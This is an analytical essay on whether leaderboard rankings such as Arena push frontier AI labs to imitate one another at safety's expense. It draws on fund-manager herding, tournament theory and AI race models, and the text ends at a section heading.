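# Relative-ranking incentives and benchmark hugging in frontier AI development

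## The claim and how it can be tested

A relative-ranking incentive is a reward that depends on someone's rank among rivals rather than on their absolute performance. Such rewards may lead to benchmark hugging, a term from finance for fund managers who charge clients for picking stocks but hold nearly the same stocks as the market index their clients compare them with. In AI, the claim concerns frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Customers, investors and the press watch how these labs' models rank on leaderboards, which are public lists of models ordered by score. According to the claim, this attention pushes the labs to copy one another, and safety suffers.

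The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its main text ranking. The table shows the top five models, the tenth and the highest-placed Chinese model for that week. The figures come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, and some differ by a point from those on Arena's own page. The last column converts each score gap into a win rate.

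| Rank | Model | Lab | Score and margin | Votes | Chance that a voter prefers the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53% |
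| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 54% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1488 ± 4 | 44,364 | 56% |

Three companies fill the top ten places, and the scores there span 26 points. The scores are close partly because labs enter several versions of a model. Six of the ten entries are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and three are versions of Google's Gemini 4. Google's best entry leads Meta's by 16 points, and Meta's leads Anthropic's by 5.

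### How votes become scores

Only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. To turn votes into scores, LMSYS, the research group that started the site, at first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Recent games then weigh more than old ones, which suits a chess player who improves or declines. Most AI models do neither once they are out, and the group had the full record of votes. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) it announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one fixed strength, R. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, write the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B as

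$$\Pr(A > B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Software then finds the strengths that would make the recorded votes most likely. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

Only differences between strengths matter here. Add the same number to every R and every predicted win rate stays as it was. Arena can therefore stretch and shift the strengths into the range that chess players know, which Arena calls "a purely cosmetic transformation". On the chess scale, with scores S, the formula becomes the one in a set of University at Buffalo lecture notes:

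$$\Pr(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

A model with a 200-point lead has a 76% chance of winning a vote against its rival. Near 50%, seven points add about one percentage point, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon gives it a 51% chance. Its 39-point lead over Kimi K3, in 22nd place, gives it a 56% chance, so it should lose about 44 of every hundred votes between them. Hays and colleagues give a similar figure for March 2026, when the top model won 58% of its contests with the model in 20th place.

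Some of the order is also noise. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places a model could hold given all the models' margins of error. On the rounded margins above, Gemini 4 Carbon could be anywhere from first to third. Claude Opus 5.5 could be no higher than third and Kimi K3 no higher than eleventh, so the list carries information, though less than 427 separate ranks suggest. First place also changes quickly. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took it on 27 September 2026 and lost it to Gemini 4 Argon four days later.

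Other leaderboards rank the models differently. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, compared Arena with Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked third on Artificial Analysis and 36th on Arena. On Arena's separate leaderboard for programming, *Coding Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led the runner-up by 107 points on the same day that the top two models in text were 7 points apart. The tight bunching applies to everyday chat, not to AI models generally.

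### Closet indexing and career risk

A stock index such as the S&P 500 defines a portfolio that anyone can copy cheaply. An active fund charges more because its manager promises to choose stocks that will outperform the index. Closet indexing means charging the active fee while holding nearly the same portfolio as the index.

Career risk, the chance of losing a job or clients for being wrong when others were right, is one common explanation. Suppose a manager thinks that a fifth of the stocks in the index are heavily overpriced, and sells them. If she is right, she does well. If she is wrong, or right but two years early, her fund trails the index and most of her rivals, and clients leave. If she keeps the stocks and they fall, she loses money, but so does nearly everyone else, and few clients fire a manager for that. A cautious manager may therefore stay close to the index even when her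 own research gives her reason not to.

There are plausible reasons to suspect the same thing of AI labs. Rivals' scores are public and change from week to week. A lab whose model comes a close fourth can still tell investors that it is at the frontier, while a lab that spent a year on an unusual design and came fortieth has to justify that choice to them. A research director might well prefer a method that a rival has already shown to work.

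The analogy is imperfect. A fund manager can match the index by buying it, but no lab can buy the average of its rivals' models. The rewards may also differ. Clients punish managers who fall behind, so the middle of the pack is safe. If a leaderboard rewards only first place, a lab gains nothing from a middle ranking, and one that trails has reason to try something risky or different.

Hays and colleagues assume this kind of winner-only reward in their mathematical model. A lab gains only when it comes first on some list it cares about, such as a list of all models, of only open-weight ones (whose parameters anyone can download), or of only those below a certain price. They allow for several lists because the overall ranking alone could not explain why labs submit models with no hope of topping it, such as the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. They measured nothing to support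 this assumption about labs' motives, but if it is roughly right, labs have a reason to look for a niche as well as a reason to copy.

The word "benchmark" is also confusing because fund managers use it to mean an index, while AI researchers use it to mean a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. "Index" is the safer word for the first meaning and "test" for the second. A fund that hugs its index ends up resembling the index, but a lab that trains hard for a test ends up with a model that is good at the test and need not resemble any other lab's model.

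### The four steps

Taken apart, the claim has four steps:

1. A high rank brings a lab money, press and staff.
2. Labs change what they do in order to gain rank.
3. The change consists of imitating rivals, and not of differentiation or gambling.
4. The imitation costs safety.

All four parts of the claim have to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim would have a 24% chance.

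**Rank brings rewards.** The best evidence would be money, customers or researchers moving after a change in rank that no change in quality explains. If two models' scores differ by less than the margin of error and the one in first place still gets far more business, rank itself is probably responsible. Evidence that buyers choose on price, or after trying the models on their own work, would count against the claim. Attention alone is weak evidence. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) reprints the leaderboard for the bank's readers, which shows that people in finance look at it but not that it affects where money goes. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) writes that people now evaluate billions of dollars of investment on Arena scores. That is a well-informed software developer's opinion, and confirming it would take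 data on actual investments.

**Labs respond.** Evidence for this step would include labs tuning models to a particular leaderboard, timing releases around it, or setting staff targets by rank. Labs that knowingly give up rank for something else would count against it. In *25 posts tagged "chatbot-arena"*, Willison quotes a speaker from Meta who says that Arena is skewed towards uses that ordinary people do not have, and that Meta tries to be guided by its own product instead. It is hard to know how much weight to give such remarks. In Souissi's comparison, Meta's Muse Wonder stood third on Arena by November 2026 but only eighth on Artificial Analysis, which would be surprising if Meta were indifferent to Arena's voters. OpenAI did worse on Arena than on Artificial Analysis, which fits a lab that either cannot please those voters or does not try hard to.

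**The response is imitation.** This is the hardest step to establish, because labs can come to resemble each other without copying. They buy similar chips, train on much of the same internet, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Herding, in the strict sense, means copying others' choices while overriding or ignoring one's own information. A clear case would be a lab that dropped a line of research because a rival had succeeded with a different one, even though the lab's own results favoured the first.

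Short of that, we can check whether models are converging in level, meaning similar overall scores, or in profile, meaning the same relative strengths and weaknesses. Two students can both score 80% on a test and miss different questions. The Arena table is evidence about level only. The little evidence above about profile points away from copying, since Claude Opus 5.5 came second on Artificial Analysis and fourth on Arena, while GPT-6 Astra came third on Artificial Analysis and 36th on Arena. Evidence that labs sought out niches, or bet heavily on approaches unlikely to succeed, would also count against imitation.

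**Imitation reduces safety.** Evidence for this claim would be a lab that shortened its testing, weakened a safeguard or released a model early, with some sign that it did so to follow a rival. Acting after the rival is not enough by itself, since the two labs may have been working to similar schedules anyway. Evidence against the claim would be a lab that held a model back and accepted a lower rank, or one that copied a rival's safeguards. Imitation need not reduce safety, because its effect depends on whom the labs imitate and whether they also copy the precautions.

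### Gaming, copying and cutting safety

Complaints about leaderboards tend to mix several practices, some of which are not misconduct. Leaderboard gaming means raising a model's rank without a matching rise in the quality that the ranking should measure. A lab can do this by entering several near-identical versions of one model and relying on luck in the voting to raise the rank of one. Hays and colleagues prove that this tactic can work under Arena's method. It doesn't involve copying other labs or require skipping safety tests.

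Copying can be honest. A lab that adopts a rival's training method because it works gets a better model and deserves the higher rank that follows. If the method also makes models refuse dangerous requests more reliably, the lab's model is safer too.

A lab can also cut safety work for reasons unrelated to leaderboards. It might drop a month of testing to meet a large customer's deadline or because the tests are expensive, even if its model is quite unlike any other lab's.

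So evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. Proof that labs game Arena would support the second step, that labs respond to rank, but not the third or fourth. It might even weaken the third slightly, since a lab that can raise its rank with easy tricks has less need to imitate other labs.

### Rank and level

Relative evaluation, which means judging someone by their standing among rivals, cannot show whether the models in a ranking are all good or all bad, because the order can be the same in both cases. For example, the safest of five unsafe models still ranks first.

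Arena's first safety ranking for agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, is a real example. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the method. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, including requests for help with hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sealed environment with no internet connection. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, came first, complying in 3.6% of its runs, or roughly 130 out of 3,675. The average was about 15%, and the worst model complied in 44.2%.

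An absolute safety standard is a requirement that a model must meet regardless of how rivals' models perform. If the standard were, for example, complying with dangerous requests in fewer than 1% of runs, all 15 models would fail it, including the winner, Thinking Machines' model. The runner-up, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, complied in 8.4% of runs, so Thinking Machines could let its model's compliance rate more than double and still keep first place.

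## What economic theory predicts when rewards depend on rank

A good argument for relative evaluation is that it filters out luck the competitors share. Suppose cheaper chips and a newly published training method raise the benchmark scores of two labs' models by 30 points each in the same year. If one lab's board pays its research director for her model's score, it pays her for those 30 points, though she did nothing to earn them. If the board pays her for the gap between the two models' scores, the 30 points cancel out.

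In symbols, lab A's result is the sum of its own effort *e*, luck *c* that hits both labs, and private luck *u*. The same goes for lab B, so the gap between them is

$$y_A - y_B = (e_A - e_B) + (u_A - u_B)$$

Subtracting B's result from A's removes the luck they share but adds B's private luck. If both labs' private luck varies equally, the gap is a better guide to A's effort than A's own result only when common luck varies more than private luck. Comparing A with the average of many rivals works better, because their private luck mostly averages out. Bengt Holmström's general rule, from *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), is that a rival's result should affect someone's pay only to the extent that it carries information about conditions they both faced. If they share no luck, tying one person's pay to the other's result just makes the pay more random.

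Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen considered pay that depends on rank alone in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). Two workers compete, the winner gets a wage W₁, the loser gets W₂, and the margin of victory makes no difference. Each worker puts in effort until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to the chance of winning, times the prize gap:

$$C'(e) = (W_1 - W_2)\, g(0)$$

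Here g(0) measures how likely a near-tie is, and so how much a little extra effort helps. If one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by 2 percentage points and the prize gap is $1 million, that unit is worth $20,000 to the worker. An employer can get the effort it wants by adjusting the prize gap, and if the workers don't mind risk, the contest works as well as paying them for output. It is also cheap to run, since the employer only has to know who did better.

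Arena fits this argument fairly well, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score each one, and a month of unusually demanding visitors affects every model. But both results assume that workers choose only how hard to work. A research director also chooses which methods to try and how much risk to take, and those choices can go wrong in two opposite ways.

### Copying to protect a reputation

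*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another and ignore what they privately know. The argument depends on what observers infer from a mistake.

Suppose two managers, Anna and Ben, each decide whether to invest in the same kind of project, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each is skilled with probability 1/2, and neither knows whether they are skilled. A skilled manager gets a signal that is right 75% of the time, and two skilled managers always get the same signal because they read the same evidence properly. An unskilled manager's signal is a coin flip. Observers see both decisions, later learn whether the project was good, and then judge each manager.

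The four combinations of skill are equally likely. The table gives the chance of each kind of mistake under each combination, assuming for now that both follow their signals.

| Anna | Ben | Chance that only Ben is wrong | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Skilled | 0 | 1/4 |
| Unskilled | Skilled | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| Skilled | Unskilled | 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
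| Unskilled | Unskilled | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

To find how likely Ben is to be skilled after a mistake, divide the rows in which he is skilled by the whole column:

$$\Pr(\text{skilled} \mid \text{wrong alone}) = \frac{0 + 1/8}{0 + 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4} = \frac{1}{6}$$

$$\Pr(\text{skilled} \mid \text{wrong together}) = \frac{1/4 + 1/8}{1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If Ben and Anna are both wrong, observers still give Ben a 1/2 chance of being skilled, so his reputation doesn't suffer. If only Ben is wrong, that chance falls to 1/6. Two skilled managers never disagree, so a disagreement rules out the possibility that both are skilled. The chance is 1/2 if only Ben is right and 9/14, or 64%, if both are right.

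Anna now decides first and invests, so Ben can tell that her signal was good, but his own is bad. The two signals are equally reliable and cancel out, which leaves a 50% chance that the project is good. If Ben declines, he will be either the only one who is right or the only one who is wrong, and his reputation will average about 33%. If he invests, and observers still believe that he follows his signal, it will average 57%.

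Observers will eventually work out that Ben invests regardless of his signal. They then learn nothing about him from his decision, and his reputation stays at 1/2 however the project turns out. That is still better than 1/3, so he keeps copying.

The copying can cost Ben's employer money. Suppose a good project earns 10 and a bad one loses 12. Anna's good signal gives her a 62.5% chance of success, so her investment is worth 1.75 on average. Ben knows both signals, which together imply an average loss of 1, but he invests anyway. An observer who sees both managers invest may count their agreement as two pieces of evidence instead of one.

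The incentive to copy usually doesn't depend on skilled managers sharing a signal. Scharfstein and Stein thought a shared signal was essential, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed otherwise in a comment on their paper. With separate signals, Ben in the example is indifferent between copying and dissenting only because the starting odds are 50:50. If projects are good 55% of the time, copying gives him an average reputation of 48% and dissenting gives him 45%, so he copies again.

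Ottaviani and Sørensen also worked out when the copying stops. Suppose Ben has private reasons to be confident in his ability. With the numbers above, he can gain by dissenting if he puts his chance of being skilled above 2/3, because observers start to read dissent as a sign of confidence. Without the shared signal, 53% would be enough. The drawback is that some managers with no such reasons then contradict their predecessors just to look confident.

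Some copying has nothing to do with reputation. Even if Ben were investing his own money, Anna's decision would be evidence about the project, and after enough people have made the same choice, it can be rational for the next investor to ignore their own information. Similarly, a lab that adopts a rival's successful method may be learning from it, though from outside this looks much the same as protecting its reputation.

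If the theory is applied to AI labs, Anna and Ben would be research directors choosing a training method, and their signals would be the results of small-scale experiments. The shared signal is plausible, since good labs read the same papers and run similar experiments. But the theory requires Ben to see Anna's choice before making his own, whereas labs keep many of their methods secret. Ben also cares only about his reputation, while a lab that picks a bad method has a worse model to sell. The most important assumption is that investors forgive a lab for a failure its rivals share. Testing it would take data on how funding changed after labs failed alone and after they failed together.

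### Who breaks from the standard choice

*Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) models managers who choose between the industry's standard method and a better new one. Observers can judge a manager who uses the standard method quite accurately, because comparing her with everyone else who uses it filters out the luck they share. A manager who innovates has few peers, so observers can't easily separate her ability from her luck. She loses her job if their estimate of her ability falls below a threshold.

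In a hypothetical example of this effect, the new method adds 3 points to a manager's results on average but triples the typical error in judging her, from 5 points to 15. The errors follow a bell curve.

| Manager's ability, measured from the firing line | Chance of being fired with the standard method | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points above | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 points above | 2.3% | 19% |
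| 10 points below | 98% | 68% |

The manager 10 points above the line refuses the better method because it makes her eight times as likely to lose her job. A very good manager can adopt it with almost no risk, and a poor one needs the confusion to have a real chance of keeping the job. In Zwiebel's model, too, managers of middling ability keep to the standard, while the best and the worst deviate from it. If this carries over to AI, imitation should be most common among labs that are doing moderately well and least common among the strongest and weakest.

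### The gamble of a lab that trails

A tournament incentive puts every lab except the leader in the poor manager's position. Suppose a lab expects its next model to finish 10 points behind the leader's, only first place pays, and the lab can choose how widely its result might vary. If results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, its chance of overtaking is

$$\Pr(\text{overtakes}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{10}{\sigma}\right)$$

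where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With a standard deviation of 5, the lab wins 2.3% of the time. With 20, it wins 31% of the time, though its model is no better on average.

The lab would even benefit from accepting a worse model on average. At a standard deviation of 20, it could give up almost 30 points of expected score and still have a better chance of first place than with the cautious plan. The exact percentages depend on assuming a bell curve. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two rivals developing superintelligence, uses a logistic curve, which makes upsets more common. On that curve, with its uncertainty parameter set to the same 5 and 20, the chances are 12% and 38%, so the riskier plan still gives the lab a better chance of first place.

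The temptation to gamble grows with the number of competitors. If ten equally good labs all play safe, so that each lab's results have a standard deviation of 5, each comes first 10% of the time. If one lab switches to a standard deviation of 20 and the others don't, it wins about 36% of the time, so a lab needn't be behind to gain from gambling.

Copying has the opposite effect on rank. If two labs' results each have standard deviation σ and correlation *r*, the gap between them has variance

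$$2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

If each lab's score has a standard deviation of 10 points and their methods are unrelated, a lab that trails by 10 points overtakes the leader 24% of the time. If it copies the leader closely enough to raise the correlation to 0.9, both models tend to succeed or fail together, and its chance falls to 1.3%. The leader, however, has an incentive to copy the follower, just as the leading boat in a two-boat race often tacks to match the boat behind.

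The predicted behavior depends on how rewards differ between ranks. When labs face a large penalty for falling below a certain rank and get similar rewards anywhere above it, theory predicts that those just above the threshold will copy others. When nearly all the reward goes to first place, it predicts that trailing labs will take risks or pursue different approaches, and only a leader has reason to stay close to what its rivals are doing. Fund managers face both kinds of incentive to some degree, so data on their holdings provide a useful test.

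AI complicates this in two ways. First, copying a good method improves a model, so a lab that is 60 points behind and can gain 50 from a published method will presumably copy it first and gamble on the last 10. Second, a lab can often keep a failed experiment private and go on selling its old model, so failure hurts it less than it hurts a fund manager, whose clients see the losses.

A common yardstick can also draw rivals' investment towards the same capabilities, as in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026).

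### What knowing rivals' positions does to safety

The theory so far leaves out safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes it in a very simple model of two rival countries. Each country's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows capability down. Both countries therefore do less safety work than would be best for them jointly. If the multiple is one, the two payoffs always add up to zero, so the countries gain nothing jointly from the safety they give up.

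*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) considers how much each competitor knows about the others, which a leaderboard might affect. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety reduces a team's speed. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

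A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level of *s* − Δ to overtake, which gives it a payoff of *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e* to stay ahead. This limit falls as the lead shrinks, which makes disaster more likely. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI works 30% of the time and causes a disaster 70% of the time.

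Armstrong and colleagues derived the average risk of disaster under three levels of information. The table applies their formulas to four cases. A higher μ means skill matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
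| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues stress the difference between total ignorance and any knowledge at all. In 2013 they thought ignorance was a fair description of AI research, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Labs today know a good deal about their own models with or without a leaderboard. A leaderboard adds knowledge of rivals, so its effect is the difference between the last two columns. That knowledge raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first case and lowers it from 56% to 42% in the third. It can lower the risk because a leader who can't see that the runner-up is far behind may cut corners needlessly.

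The model also doesn't include imitation. Teams give up safety because they are racing, and would do so even if their designs had nothing in common. If rank harms safety this way, the harm doesn't depend on the third step of the claim, that labs copy one another.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a case in which information helps. In their model, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. Continuing risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. While the risk is low, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, each would prefer to stop if the other stops too.

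If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, as the only one still going, will prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, a firm that stops may fall behind for a long time before its rival responds. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

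Faster news isn't always better, though. When each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational, quick detection means it loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. That can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately.

The two models involve different information, and a leaderboard supplies mostly the kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It shows how good rivals' released AI models are, but not whether a rival has stopped developing, because neither a lab that has paused nor one that is keeping a stronger model in-house posts a new entry.

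### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Labs might develop AI too fast even if nobody cared who was ahead, because each bears only part of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate this effect from the effect of competing for the lead. In Gan's model, three labs choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable during a critical period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

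Racing labs get through the stretch in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance is 4%. Removing the contest for the lead first eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk. If the shared danger is removed first, the contest accounts for less of the difference. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

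These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the contest accounts for any speed that the model's other forces can't explain. Gan calls the percentages illustrative. They show how much the contest would have to contribute if labs raced at that pace, but they don't measure its actual contribution.

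Gan's result on open publication depends less on the numbers and is a bigger problem for the claim. If every lab published its capability findings immediately and in full, the others could copy them, so no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Actual publication is slower and leaves a lot out, so labs can still hope to get ahead for a while, but the result does mean that more imitation can make AI development safer.

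### Releasing too early and waiting too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a less comforting result about similarity. In its model, two firms each have an AI system and two periods in which to release it. Each system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe system causes a disaster on release, and the firm pays a liability of *L* and withdraws it. If both firms are on the market, they split the customers, and each gets half the profit or pays half the liability it would have had alone.

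A firm that releases in the first period finds out whether its system is safe, and so does its rival. A firm that waits runs a private beta test, a trial before release. The test catches an unsafe system with probability β and never raises a false alarm. Two more numbers matter:

- *k* is the share of customers that a firm with a safe system keeps if it released first and its rival arrives later. It is above one half, and the excess is the first-mover advantage.
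- ρ is the correlation between the two systems' risks. At 0 they are unrelated, and at 1 both systems are safe or both are unsafe.

Choi and colleagues focus on cases where an early release on its own loses money on average. Otherwise, both firms would want to release immediately even if they could coordinate, and competition would change nothing.

In this example, λ = 0.5 and *L* = 1.2, so an early release loses 0.1 on average in the first period. The beta test is perfect, the two periods count equally, and the first mover keeps 75% of the customers. Since testing reveals everything for free, the firms earn the most in total if both wait. The table shows one firm's expected profit under each combination of choices, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas.

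| | Both wait | It releases, rival waits | It waits, rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated risks (ρ = 0) | 0.375 | 0.338 | 0.313 | 0.325 |
| Identical risks (ρ = 1) | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.200 |

With unrelated risks, each firm does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival waits, waiting earns 0.375 and releasing earns 0.338. If the rival releases, releasing earns 0.325 and waiting earns 0.313. It is therefore stable for both firms to wait or for both to release early. Choi and colleagues call the early release a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out, since each firm releases only because it expects the other to, and both would have earned more if both had waited.

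With identical risks, releasing early pays more whatever the rival does. Both firms release and earn 0.200 each, when they could have had 0.250.

Similar risks make the race worse because a head start has value only if the rival's system also turns out to be safe. Both systems are safe 25% of the time when the risks are unrelated and 50% of the time when they are identical. Since the first mover gets an extra 25% of the market, the head start is worth 0.063 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. If it is worth more than 0.1, the expected loss from releasing alone, early release is the better choice whatever the rival does. If it is worth between 0.05 and 0.1, fear of missing out can set off a race. If the first mover kept only 60% of the customers and the risks were unrelated, the head start would be worth 0.025, and both firms would wait.

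The lower limit of 0.05 comes from the assumption that two firms releasing together also split the loss. This assumption is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It is harder to defend for a single catastrophe, where two unsafe systems on the market could easily be worse than one.

Imperfect tests can also produce the opposite failure, in which both firms wait even though they would earn more in total by releasing. A release then gives information about safety that the test did not, so if the systems share the same risk, each firm would like the other to go first. For example, if the risks are identical, λ = 0.6, *L* = 1, the test catches 80% of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 60% of the customers, a firm that releases alone earns 0.04. Its rival watches, learns whether its own system is safe, and earns 0.16. Neither wants to go first,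 so both wait and earn a combined 0.184, compared with 0.200 if one or both had released.

This delay is too long only from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that society does best if neither firm releases early, provided a disaster would do enough harm to outsiders and the two periods count about equally. In that case, free-riding on a rival's experiment helps the public, even though it costs the firms money.

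Whether the firms race or wait too long depends largely on how likely the system is to be unsafe. With *L* = 1, equal periods and a first mover that keeps 75% of the customers, a race can occur when that chance is between 50% and 60%. From 60% to about 73%, the firms may wait too long. Above about 73%, neither firm releases early, with or without competition. These thresholds exclude races driven purely by fear of missing out, which can also occur at some of the higher risks.

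Some of this fits AI labs well. Labs test models privately before release, rivals learn from one another's public failures, and similar training methods could well produce similar faults. A lab can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

The size of the first-mover advantage is much less certain. Choi and colleagues point to user data that improves later models, AI that speeds up a lab's own research, and the cost of switching suppliers, but they do not estimate any of these. Releasing first also differs from ranking first, since a lab can release six months late and still top a leaderboard with a better model. Leaderboards might shrink the first-mover advantage, because customers can use them to see when a better model is available.

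It is also unclear how often the expected loss from an early release exceeds the profit. If the liability equals the profit (*L* = 1), the system has to be more likely unsafe than safe, which is unlikely for a routine chatbot update. If the liability is 99 times the profit, a risk of just over 1% is enough. So the model applies only when a system could do enormous damage and the lab expects to pay for a good part of it.

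Finally, the model takes the firms' similarity as given. Firms don't choose to resemble each other, and no ranking pushes them to. Under its assumptions, the model supports a link from similarity to early release, but it is not evidence that leaderboards make firms similar.

Choi and colleagues also leave out spending on safety, which competition can increase. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider sells access to its model to other firms, which bear some of the cost when the model does harm. These customers will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally increases that investment. The paper's main analysis includes only one provider, though, so we can't tell from it whether competition between labs would have the same effect.

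## What fund managers do when they are judged against an index

Theory predicts that people copy others when falling behind is heavily penalized and gamble when only the top places are rewarded. American mutual funds are a good test of both predictions because they have to publish their holdings every quarter. Economists can see how far each manager departs from the index and from other funds, and then follow what happens to the manager's job.

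### Measuring the distance from an index

The usual measure of this distance is Active Share, which Martijn Cremers and Antti Petajisto introduced in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?* (2009). It is the fraction of a fund's holdings that differs from its index:

$$\text{Active Share} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| w_{\text{fund},i} - w_{\text{index},i} \right|$$

The two *w*'s are the percentages of the fund and of the index in stock *i*. Suppose an index has 40% in stock A, 30% in B and 30% in C, and a fund holds 45%, 30% and 25%. The differences of 5, 0 and 5 points add up to 10, and half of that is an Active Share of 5%. The formula halves the sum because it counts the same money twice, once as the extra 5% in A and once as the missing 5% in C. A client who puts $10,000 into this fund has in effect bought $9,500 of the index and let the manager choose what to do with the other $500.

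Tracking error is an older measure, based on returns instead of holdings. It is the standard deviation of the gap between the fund's return and the index's:

$$\text{Tracking error} = \text{sd}\left(R_{\text{fund}} - R_{\text{index}}\right)$$

A fund with a tracking error of 5% a year finishes within 5 percentage points of its index in about two years out of three, if the gap between their returns averages zero and follows a bell curve.

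Petajisto (2013), in *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance*, uses both measures because either can mislead without the other. Imagine an index of 50 industries with 20 stocks in each. A manager who picks one stock from every industry and keeps the industries' weights unchanged has an Active Share of about 95%. Her tracking error is still low, because her good and bad picks largely cancel out. Another manager could keep most of the index and put the rest into technology stocks, which tend to rise and fall together. His Active Share would be much lower and his tracking error higher. Petajisto's examples from 2009 include funds of both kinds:

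| Fund | Active Share | Tracking error | What the manager did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard 500 | about 0% | about 0% | Copied the index openly |
| RiverSource Disciplined Equity | 44% | 3.1% | Held 276 stocks, close to the index |
| GMO Quality | 65% | 12.9% | Bet on broad groups of stocks |
| FMI Large Cap | 95% | 5.4% | Held 24 stocks across many industries |
| Sequoia | 97% | 14.1% | Held 22 stocks, some in very large amounts |

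A closet indexer scores low on both measures and charges for active management anyway. Petajisto puts the RiverSource fund in this group.

### Who loses their job

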